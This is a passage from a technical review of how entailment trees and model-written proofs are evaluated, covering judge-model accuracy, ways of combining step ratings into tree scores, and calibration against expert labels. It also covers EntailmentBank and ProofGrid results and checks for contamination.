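Weir and colleagues also tested how well models could reproduce the experts' verdicts. *Precision* is now the share of accepted steps that are valid, and *recall* is the share of valid steps that the judge accepts. They combined the two in a score that gives precision more weight:

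$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

No judge reached 70 out of 100. The best was a small classifier trained on GPT-4's labels, which scored 66 on the science steps and 56 on HotpotQA. GPT-4, given the rules and worked examples, scored 59 and 53. It accepted 90% of the valid science steps, but only 55% of the science steps it accepted were valid. A judge that accepted every step in a set where 27% were valid would score about 32.

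Precision mattered more than recall because the judge was intended for TREEWISE, a system that searches for proofs. TREEWISE proposes premises for a hypothesis, then premises for those, until every branch rests on a source text. It considers about 40 candidate steps for each statement, so rejecting a valid one does little harm. Accepting an invalid one wastes effort on its premises and can produce a complete tree that doesn't prove the hypothesis. When most candidates are invalid, even a fairly accurate judge can accept many invalid steps. If 27 of 100 candidates are valid, a judge that accepts 90% of valid steps and rejects 80% of invalid ones will accept about 24 valid steps and 15 invalid ones.

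When an evaluator scores a finished tree, no other candidate can replace a wrongly rejected step, so a valid proof loses marks. Reference matching has the same fault. Precision also depends on the share of steps that are valid. GPT-4, using BaRDa's instructions, had a precision of 40% on RDTE's science steps and 82% on BaRDa, whose annotators accepted far more steps. Evaluators should therefore report *sensitivity*, the share of valid steps that the judge accepts, and *specificity*, the share of invalid steps that it rejects.

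These scores are out of date because the judges are from 2023 or earlier. The rules and expert labels are still useful for testing newer judges.

### From steps to a whole tree

With yes-or-no verdicts, one rejected step fails the whole tree. If the judge gives ratings, the evaluator has to choose how to combine them.

For TREEWISE, GPT-4 rates each step under RDTE's rules, and the tree's score is the lowest rating any of its steps received. A tree with steps rated 5, 5 and 2 scores 2, whereas averaging the ratings would give 4 and hide the bad step. On EntailmentBank questions, this score rose from 71.6 to 75.2 when TREEWISE used judges trained on GPT-4's labels. Some of that gain may be circular, since GPT-4 also did the final scoring. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns about the same problem when one family of judges supplies both the training reward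 and the final evaluation, and recommends using a different judge or a held-out set of human labels.

The lowest rating identifies the weakest step but ignores the number of steps. To estimate how many trees are entirely valid, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, multiplied step validity rates instead. Three annotators judged 100 steps from each of three systems without knowing which system wrote them. They found 82% of the steps from the team's best system valid, compared with 65% from a smaller copy of the 2021 EntailmentBank model. If $v$ is the share of valid steps and tree $i$ has $|T_i|$ steps, the expected share of fully valid trees in a set $D$ is:

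$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} v^{|T_i|}$$

With $v$ = 0.82, a one-step tree has an 82% chance of being valid, a two-step tree 0.82 × 0.82 = 67%, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues averaged over the lengths of the trees they observed and got about 58%. The lengths of the gold trees in EntailmentBank's test set give the same answer, if each tree in the longest group counts as seven steps:

| Steps | Trees | Chance that every step is valid | Expected valid trees |
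|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 82% | 71.3 |
| 2 | 84 | 67% | 56.5 |
| 3 | 52 | 55% | 28.7 |
| 4 | 38 | 45% | 17.2 |
| 5 | 28 | 37% | 10.4 |
| 6 or more | 51 | 25% | 12.7 |
| All | 340 | 58% | 196.8 |

At 65% per step, the same calculation gives 35%, which matches the reported figure for the copy of the 2021 model. It's important to calculate each tree's chance before averaging. Putting the average length of 3.2 steps into the formula would give 53%.

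The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of being valid and that errors are independent, but neither assumption may hold. If 18% of the steps in a set of three-step trees are invalid, the calculation gives 55% valid trees. The actual share could be as low as 46%, if each invalid step is in a different tree, or as high as 82%, if every step in the affected trees is invalid.

Human ratings from Hong and colleagues, for trees built with distractors, allow a rough check on estimating tree validity by multiplying step validity rates. Given the tree lengths in the test set, METGEN's step validity rate of 70% predicts that 41% of trees will be valid, close to the actual 39%. The 2021 model's rate of 38% predicts only 14%, but the actual share was 26%. That model's errors probably clustered in its longer trees. Multiplying the rates gives a reasonable first estimate, but people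 should also judge some whole trees where possible.

### Steps that build on an earlier mistake

Suppose the second step in a five-step chain is invalid, but each later step follows correctly from the one before. If each step is judged only on its own premises, four of the five are valid, so the step validity rate is 80%. If steps built on a mistake also count as wrong, only the first is valid and the rate is 20%. The proof fails under both rules. Only the 80% rate should be used in the product formula, because the 20% rate already includes the mistake's effect on later steps. A published step score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the judges used.

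Judge models often miss these knock-on effects. When a model reads a whole chain at once, it may accept a late step because the step follows from an earlier claim that was itself wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, introduced a method called ARES to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. Start with the given facts as the only premises.
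2. Have a language model estimate the probability that the next claim follows from the premises kept so far.
3. Keep the claim as a premise with that probability, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue to the end of the chain.
5. Repeat the whole process many times and average the probabilities for each claim.

Suppose the first claim has a 60% chance of following from the facts. The second has a 90% chance of following if the first is kept, but only 10% if it isn't. The second claim's score is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A judge that assumed the first claim would score the second at 0.9.

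The paper's example uses abstract rules. One rule leads from H3 to AZ and another from SG to C6, but no rule leads from AZ to SG. The chain correctly derives AZ, then uses a nonexistent rule to derive SG and a real rule to derive C6. A plain judge model, shown the whole chain, rejected SG but gave C6 a score of 1. ARES gave C6 a 0 because it had already discarded SG.

You et al. compared ARES with several other methods, using GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. Each score below is the average of F1 for correct steps and F1 for incorrect steps, out of 100. The last column gives the best result from ROSCOE and ReCEval, two older families of measures that compare claims in pairs and so can miss errors that involve several premises.

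| Test | ARES | Plain judge | Judging each step on all earlier claims | Best older measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (maths solutions) | 64.0 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | 70.8 | 38.1 | 69.9 | 57.1 |
| ClaimTrees (abstract rules) | 90.3 | 62.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 63.3 | 53.0 | 42.8 | 48.3 |

ARES does far better than the other methods on ClaimTrees, which You and colleagues built so that an early error would spread through the chain. It scored at least 89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40. On PRMBench it ties with the plain judge, and on DeltaBench it barely beats the simpler method of judging each step on everything before it. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the plain judge scored 67.5 on PRMBench and ARES scored 63.6.

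The guarantees in the paper's title limit only the error that comes from averaging a finite number of runs. If the underlying model consistently classifies an invalid step as valid, more runs won't correct the mistake.

An entailment tree is simpler to evaluate because it already shows which premises each conclusion uses. The evaluator can judge every step on its immediate premises, then mark every conclusion above a failed step as unsupported. One set of judgements therefore gives both step rates.

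### How recent judges do

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 judges on solutions to recent mathematical olympiad problems written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, about 16 minutes a step. They counted any step that rested on an earlier mistake as wrong. The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge that accepts every step scores 0.

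GPT-5 scored 85.8 on judging individual steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 60.4 and Llama 3.3 70B 18.4. The weak judges accepted nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The expert caught the mistake, but a judge model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score as a judge from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. GPT-5 was better at finding the first error when it had to label every step than when it only had to name the first wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, which is a good reason not to let a model judge its own proofs.

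VerifierBench, part of *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is a harder test with newer judges. It contains 888 model-written proofs of university-level mathematics. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Looking only for the first error is less reliable, because that error may be a harmless slip in notation. Each judge must classify the proof as valid or invalid and give an explanation. Another model compares that explanation with the expert's, and its assessments agreed with people's 96.7% of the time.

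| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

Two of these judges accepted at least half of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions or notation. It rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the fourth column shows that its reasons didn't match the expert's in about a quarter of those cases. An evaluator who uses a judge to locate bad steps should therefore check its explanations as well as its yes-or-no verdicts.

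Kong and colleagues chose to keep proofs on which repeated automatic checks disagreed, so these rates are for hard cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer the strongest models. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 0.95 for newer judges such as Claude Fable 5.1, but on a different task. Those judges decided whether the record of an AI agent's work met listed criteria, which is closer to finding evidence than to deciding whether a conclusion follows.

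Judging open-ended answers is harder still. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two physicians label 305 pieces of a small model's reasoning about 40 real urology cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 90% of the good pieces but rejected only 41% of the bad ones, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 21% of the bad ones.

Their alternative uses a language model only to judge whether a set of earlier statements supports a later one. A program then works backwards from each statement. A statement needs only one supporting set, but every statement in that set must also trace back to the description of the case. Entailment trees have the same requirement, but here the program has to find the links. With GPT-OSS-120B making the judgements, balanced F1 rose from 0.340 to 0.577. The best direct judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.568, but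 a difference that small means little with 305 items. On a sample from Hard2Verify, the best direct judge scored 0.724 and the program 0.676.

The medical result is also weaker evidence about entailment than the mathematical results. The physicians marked statements down for being incorrect, hedged or only partly true, but such a statement can still follow from the ones before it. A judge that could follow the argument may have accepted some of these statements because it lacked clinical knowledge.

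*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) shows that direct judging can fail to give credit for unfamiliar proofs, although it is meant to. The paper tests judges on solutions to linear equations, where a program can determine exactly which steps are valid. Models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid ones that took another route, especially when they had to find the first invalid step. Such a judge has much the same bias as a single gold tree. Majority voting could make this worse, because a mistake that the judge makes in most runs becomes the final verdict.

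Combining several judgements can still work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B matched GPT-5.2 by judging each proof 12 times with eight different prompts, such as one for checking individual steps and one for looking for flaws. It accepted a proof only if at least eight of the 12 judgements were favourable. The researchers used labelled proofs to choose the prompts and the threshold. Different prompts may expose mistakes that repeating one prompt would miss.

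Training on expert labels also helps. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. The model's balanced F1 on 94 held-out proofs rose from 61.5 to 79.1, and to 82.1 when a proof had to pass all eight checks. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs.

### Calibrating a judge on expert labels

An evaluator can't predict from mathematics scores how a judge will handle school science, where the facts are easier but the standard for whether a conclusion follows is looser, so the judge has to be tested on the task itself. Experts label a random sample of the tested model's steps without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two experts should label each step, because RDTE's annotators often overlooked a condition. The evaluator uses one part of the sample to choose the prompt and the cut-off, and the rest to estimate the judge's sensitivity,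 $q_1$, and specificity, $q_0$. Using the same labels for both purposes would make the judge look better than it is.

If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all the model's steps, Lee and colleagues estimate the true share of valid steps as:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of the steps, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The estimated share of valid steps is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50. The raw score is ten points too high because the judge accepts many invalid steps.

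The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the judge's own rates. With $n$ judged steps and expert labels for $m_1$ valid and $m_0$ invalid ones, the standard error is approximately:

$$SE = \frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

In the example, judging 1,000 steps and labelling 200, half of them valid, gives a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. Judging an unlimited number of steps would only reduce the margin to 9 points. The 200 expert labels are themselves a random sample and would give a margin of about 7 points without the judge, so a judge this inaccurate adds nothing to the estimate. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the margin would be about 5 points, and the judge would be worth using.

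In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the denominator of the correction formula. When $J$ is small, the correction magnifies every error in the rates. $J$ can also vary between the models being judged. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

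In a small example, two models each get half their steps right, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.80 for model A but 0.60 for model B, whose mistakes are harder to spot. The judge therefore accepts 55% of A's steps and 65% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's sensitivity and specificity gives 50% and 64%, so B's false lead grows from 10 points to 14. Each model needs its own expert labels, just as it needs its own audit when the evaluator corrects a matching score.

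A judge that is accurate on individual steps can still be unreliable on whole trees. If a judge passes 95% of valid steps (sensitivity) and rejects 80% of invalid ones (specificity), and its errors are independent, it will pass only 86% of valid three-step trees and 18% of three-step trees with one bad step. To report the share of valid trees, the evaluator should have experts label whole trees and use those labels to correct the share that the judge passes. Steps from the same tree are not independent, so even when the target is the share of valid steps, the evaluator should calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole trees.

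## How strong language models score

Dalvi and colleagues set the baseline in 2021 with a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Its scores on the 340 test questions depended heavily on which facts it received. All figures are percentages.

| Facts supplied | Leaf F1 | All leaves correct | Step F1 | Whole tree matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold leaves only | 99.0 | 89.4 | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Gold leaves and distractors | 89.1 | 48.8 | 41.4 | 25.6 |
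| Full corpus | 39.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 2.9 |

The model matched about 120 trees when given only the gold leaves, and about 10 when the facts came from the whole corpus. With only the gold leaves, it used exactly the right ones in 304 trees, so most of its failures came from how it combined them. With the full corpus, it had the right leaves in only 13 trees, so it could have matched at most 13 however well it reasoned.

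### Models trained on the expert trees

Scores have risen slowly since then. *Natural Logic at the Core* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares its system, NLDR, with earlier published results. The table gives the percentage of trees that matched completely.

| System | Year | Gold leaves only | Distractors | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 2021 | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| METGEN | 2022 | 36.5 | 27.7 | 8.6 |
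| NLProofS | 2022 | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| SEER | 2024 | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |
| NLDR | 2025 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 13.2 |

The first row uses the figures from Dalvi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues list lower figures for the 2021 system (34.4, 23.2 and 1.2), probably because they are for a smaller version of T5. NLProofS, from *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, uses a separate model to check the steps as it builds a tree. SEER and NLDR use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out steps and receives a reward for good ones.

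NLDR gets its rewards from *natural logic*, which compares words directly instead of translating sentences into formulas. A sunflower is a flower, so "there are sunflowers in the garden" entails "there are flowers in the garden". The word "no" reverses the direction, since "there are no flowers" entails "there are no sunflowers". During training, NLDR scores its steps as follows:

1. The model picks some premises and writes a conclusion.
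2. A language model splits the conclusion and the hypothesis into short chunks, and a program pairs them up.
3. A classifier labels each pair with one of seven relations, such as equivalent, more specific or opposite.
4. Another classifier looks for contexts that reverse a relation, as "no" does.
5. A program combines the labels into a verdict of entailment or contradiction, and multiplies their probabilities to get the reward.

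According to the paper's summary, this score compares intermediate conclusions with the hypothesis. It therefore rewards progress towards the hypothesis, so a conclusion could earn a high reward without following from its premises.

Natural logic itself may not have helped much. When Shi and colleagues replaced it with the score from an ordinary entailment classifier, the match rate with gold leaves fell from 42.6% to 41.5%, a difference of about four trees. NLDR leads the 2021 model by 7 points in that condition, which is about the margin of error if the two sets of results are treated as unrelated. Its 11-point lead with distractors is more convincing, especially since its T5 model is about 14 times smaller than the 2021 model.

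NLDR improved on the 2021 model much more in reproducing the expert's structure than in overall score. With gold leaves, every step matched the expert's in 55.3% of NLDR's trees, compared with 38.2% of the 2021 model's. But in about 43 trees, NLDR got every step right and still failed on the wording of a conclusion, compared with about 10 for the 2021 model. Some of those conclusions were probably bad, since a smaller model writes worse sentences, but BLEURT also rejects some good ones.

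### GPT-4 with prompts

Shi and colleagues also list full-corpus results for GPT-4, which previous researchers had prompted in three ways. It matched 10.5% to 11.0% of the trees. NLDR matched about seven more trees than GPT-4 did with its best prompt, which is too small a difference to rank the two systems.

Shi and colleagues' table suggests that GPT-4 scored lower because it often chose different leaves from the expert's, though they attribute the score to losing track of earlier steps in long chains. With the best prompt, GPT-4 chose exactly the expert's leaves for 12.0% of the questions, and 11.0% of its trees matched completely. So when it had the right leaves, it nearly always reproduced the rest of the tree, although the matching trees were probably short. The other 88% had already failed on the choice of leaves, so the score reveals very little about how well GPT-4 combines facts.

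Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a more elaborate method. The model predicts the shape of the proof, and a program finds three expert trees of similar shape to use as examples. GPT-4 then selects facts, proposes several next steps and rates them. After each step, it compares the new conclusion with the hypothesis and writes itself a hint about what is still missing. The table shows the results on EntailmentBank and two other datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

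| Dataset | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Graph similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| AR-LSAT (law school logic puzzles) | 0.595 | 0.093 | 0.010 |
| PrOntoQA (artificial categories) | 0.852 | 0.826 | 0.533 |

GPT-4 scored 0.295, 0.128 and 0.105 on EntailmentBank with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Llama 3 70B with the full method came close to GPT-4, scoring 0.334, 0.170 and 0.145.

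These scores are hard to compare with T5's because it is unclear which facts GPT-4 received. In an example in the paper, GPT-4 picks from a list of at least 24 sentences, which fits both the distractor condition and the full-corpus condition, where a search program usually supplies 25 sentences. Zheng and colleagues also left out one-step trees, which are the easiest.

Without one-step trees, T5 scored about 0.86 on leaves and 0.27 on steps when given a list of facts that included distractors. If GPT-4 was given the same kind of list, it did far worse than T5. But when T5 had to work from the full corpus, it scored 0.40 on leaves and 0.07 on steps, even with one-step trees included. If GPT-4 was working from search results, its step score was more than twice T5's.

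The full-corpus condition seems more likely. If the list had contained all the gold leaves, a program that cited every sentence on it would have scored about 0.3 on leaves, not far below GPT-4. In Shi and colleagues' full-corpus results, GPT-4 scored a step F1 of 0.158 with a similar prompting method, close to the 0.150 that Zheng and colleagues report for that method.

Scores also fell steeply on deeper trees. For trees with five levels, GPT-4's leaf F1 was 0.135 when the proof formed a single chain and 0.100 when it branched. Scores this low suggest that the method often failed to produce a usable proof, so they are poor evidence of how well GPT-4 judges individual steps.

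In *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, Gupta (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning more directly. Gupta tried a range of prompts on several models and fine-tuned models on EntailmentBank, using extra training examples, a planned order of examples and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model beat every prompting strategy on several measures of structure and meaning. Fine-tuning is therefore useful for producing trees like the experts', but part of the gain may come from the model learning the annotators' habits.

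### What people found in ChatGPT's proofs

For *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, three students read proofs that four systems wrote for 50 EntailmentBank questions. Here the systems had to choose each answer as well as prove it. GPT-3 and ChatGPT did both from prompts. Entailer and FAME, the paper's own system, use a much smaller T5 model and build a proof step by step.

| System | Valid steps | Proofs whose conclusion supports the chosen answer | Proofs with no faults |
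|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 23.2% | 72% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 38.3% | 52% | 14% |
| Entailer | 48.0% | 82% | 24% |
| FAME | 66.0% | 82% | 46% |

GPT-3 answered 86% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 92%, but only two of GPT-3's proofs and seven of ChatGPT's had no faults. The students never compared these proofs with a gold tree, so the low number of faultless proofs can't be due to mismatches with a reference.

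The step figures are somewhat harsh because the students counted a step as invalid if it merely repeated a premise, although such a step is strictly valid. The prompts may also have affected the figures, and the researchers acknowledge that better prompts might have produced better proofs. The figures are mainly of historical interest because they come from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT.

### Proofs that a program can check

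Newer models have done much better on proofs that a program can check. ProofGrid, a benchmark Arkoudas and Batzoglou published in 2026, tests 24 models on 15 tasks, including writing proofs, finding errors in them and filling gaps. The problems use only abstract symbols, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The proofs are written in a small formal language defined in the prompt, and a program checks every step.

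In the basic writing task, the model has to name a rule of inference for each step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report two scores, one from a strict checker and one from a lenient checker. The strict checker rejects any departure from the language's rules. The lenient one repairs punctuation and accepts small slips, such as deriving "B and A" where the proof needs "A and B", but still rejects conclusions that don't follow.

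In a harder task, each step lists up to five statements and a conclusion without naming a rule, and the checker tests whether the statements entail the conclusion. The format is similar to an entailment tree, but the checker uses strict logic instead of everyday judgement.

| Model | Basic proofs, strict | Basic proofs, lenient | Harder proofs, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% |
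| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% |

The best models have essentially solved the basic task. On the harder one, results depended on the type of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every problem of one type, but no model reached 40% on another, in which the formulas together encode a counting argument. The contradiction in these problems appears only when the model combines all the formulas, which a three-step argument about ash and sunlight doesn't require.

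#### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Many of the failed proofs contained elementary mistakes. In one, GPT-5.2 established that at least one of two statements was true, then concluded that the second was true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one bad step from each logically faulty proof by nine leading models, then asked the model that wrote the proof whether the step's conclusion followed. Every model rejected all of its own bad steps. Each model's average difficulty rating for these questions was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

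These models rejected every step and also gave appropriate counterexamples, which a model that always answered "no" would not have done. So a bad step in a long proof is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the inference, since it may understand the inference and still get it wrong while keeping track of everything else. These results don't show that models can reliably check their own work, because a short logical inference is much easier to judge than a step in a university-level proof, where recent judge models still accept many errors.

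Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn these results into an *epistemic stability index*. If $f$ is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects, the index is:

$$ESI = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + 5f)}{\log 6}$$

For GPT-5.2, 58 of 300 proofs had a known conflict with the model's own judgements, so the share $f$ is 19% and the index is 0.62. They mistakenly interpret this index as a nearly 40% chance that a random proof has such a conflict, but the logarithm exaggerates small values of $f$. Only two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had known conflicts in more than half their proofs, although five have an index below 0.5. The true shares may be somewhat higher, since a formatting error can hide a logical one, but an evaluator should report $f$ itself.

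Arkoudas and Batzoglou also estimate that about 0.9% of the lines in GPT-5.2's proofs contained a logical error, compared with 4.0% for GPT-5. If errors were independent, a 50-line proof would have no logical errors 63% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 13% of the time for GPT-5. A three-step proof would have none 97% and 88% of the time. Everyday inferences have different error rates, but a model that often fails on long formal proofs could still get nearly all short ones right.

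#### More recent proofs

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026) tests whether models can prove that a changed program still behaves like the original. Each model attempted 200 tasks. For the models listed as Sol and Opus, each kind of derivation error occurred in at most seven tasks. Luna broke a rule of the proof format in 77 tasks and left premises unconnected to the argument in 57.

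The paper also found that an argument can be invalid even when each of its claims is valid. In an entailment tree, this could happen if every step were valid but the last one relied on a statement that no earlier step had proved. The tree's labels make such gaps easy to find, as long as the evaluator checks the connections between steps as well as the steps themselves.

Models have also written proofs at the level of mathematical research. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP, and it had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean. After results like these, it is hard to argue that a leading model scores poorly on school science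 because it can't connect three facts.

### Why match scores are low

A low match score could mean that a model reasons badly, that it hasn't learned the annotators' conventions, or that the measure rejects good proofs. Each explanation predicts different results.

If **invalid reasoning** is the cause, people who read the unmatched trees should find bad steps in most of them. That was true of the early systems. Students who judged unmatched trees for Hong and colleagues found at least 73% of them invalid, and most of ChatGPT's steps in 2022 were invalid too. The formal results make this explanation much less likely for the best models of late 2026. They don't rule it out, because a model writing about whales or volcanoes has no proof checker to reject sloppy steps and can leave out an "obvious" premise. On *HOLogicBench*, for instance, a judge model found reasoning errors in 15% of the outputs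 with correct answers.

If models don't know the experts' conventions, showing them examples that follow those conventions should raise the match score even when their reasoning stays the same. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4. Its graph similarity was 0.100 when the examples were expert trees on similar topics, 0.158 when they were similar in shape to the proof GPT-4 expected to write, and 0.205 when they were chosen to resemble the gold tree's actual shape. Choosing examples by the gold tree's shape gives GPT-4 some information about the right structure, but the rise from 0.100 to 0.158 required no knowledge of the gold tree.

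The fine-tuning results also fit this explanation. NLDR uses a T5 model with 770 million parameters, which is unlikely to reason better than GPT-4, yet it matched slightly more full-corpus trees. Models also transfer poorly from one set of proofs to another. With distractors, the 2021 model matched 79% of EntailmentBank's one-step trees. When Dalvi and colleagues tested it without further training on eQASC, a separate collection of one-step proofs, it matched 26%, although it had only ten sentences to choose from. eQASC's list of valid proofs is incomplete, which may explain some of the drop.

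ProofGrid gives a cleaner estimate of how much conventions can lower scores, because its checker also tests the logic. Moving from strict to lenient checking raised the models' scores on the basic task by 19 points on average, and DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 21% to 60%. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct proof in plain English but failed because it misread how the formal language groups the parts of a long "and" statement, even though the prompt stated the rule. EntailmentBank's annotators never wrote down many of their habits, such as when to join three facts at once, so a prompted model has to guess them.

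If the measure is at fault, many unmatched trees should be valid. One sign of this is that the human rating in the no-distractor condition was 58%, while matching gave about 35%. ProofGrid has an example with much stronger models. For one problem, the theorem prover Vampire produced a 17-step proof by contradiction, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4 all found the same direct proof in eight steps. If Vampire's proof were the gold tree, four of the eight steps would match, giving a step F1 of 0.32 and an overall score of 0. Yet the checker accepts the shorter proof, and most readers would prefer it.

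The size of this effect depends on the facts supplied. A model with a similar style that produced no invalid trees would score around 70%, judging by how many valid trees matched in Hong and colleagues' ratings without distractors.

The limit is probably much lower with a full corpus. FAME matched 11.9% of gold trees in that condition, while readers found no faults in 46% of its proofs for the question-answering task. If both figures described the same proofs, only about a quarter of the faultless proofs would match the gold trees. This estimate is rough because the readers saw only 50 proofs and accepted those that gave good support for a wrong answer. But it suggests that a model could reason perfectly from the full corpus and still get a low score.

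To find out which explanation applies to a current model, an evaluator can run it twice on the same questions, once with a bare description of the format and once with the annotators' guidelines and several expert trees. People then judge a sample from both runs without knowing which is which:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Most unmatched trees are invalid in both runs | The model reasons badly on this task |
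| The guidelines raise the match rate but not the share of valid trees | The model didn't know the conventions |
| Most unmatched trees are valid even with the guidelines | The measure rejects good proofs |

More than one of these can be true at once.

### Whether models have already seen the trees

Dalvi and colleagues put EntailmentBank online in 2021, using questions from the older ARC dataset. Later benchmarks such as STREET reuse its trees. Any model trained on web text since 2021 may have seen the gold trees, a problem known as *contamination*.

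Contamination should raise match scores, so it can't explain low ones, but it makes high ones harder to interpret. A new model that matched 70% of the trees might be reasoning well or remembering them. Even a model that had never seen the test trees could have learned the annotators' habits from the 1,313 public training trees. That would make the comparison between fine-tuned and prompted models less clear, because the prompted model would also have had some training on the task.

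To check for memorisation, the evaluator can give the model a question and answer without any facts and ask for a proof. The facts in WorldTree have distinctive wording, such as "by increasing heat energy" in the definition of melting, so a model that reproduces several of them word for word has probably seen them before. Shuffling the sentence labels also helps, because a model that has memorised "sent2 & sent5" will then cite the wrong facts, but it won't catch a model that remembers the sentences themselves.

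A better test for contamination is to have annotators write trees for unpublished questions and compare the model's score on these with its score on the old ones. With 200 new trees and the 340 public test questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points if the model matches half of each set, so this comparison can detect only fairly heavy contamination. The new trees need to follow the same guidelines and have the same mix of lengths as the old ones. Otherwise, a change in the annotators' habits could look like memorisation.

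Programs can generate new formal problems far more easily, but a new problem may still be of a familiar kind. Some of ProofGrid's harder problems are puzzles about colouring the points of a network, rewritten as abstract formulas. In more than a dozen of the 70 problems of this type, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the puzzle behind the formulas and used it to plan its proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou don't regard this as cheating, because working out the hidden structure takes real reasoning. But it means a score on new problems can partly reflect what a model learned from older ones.
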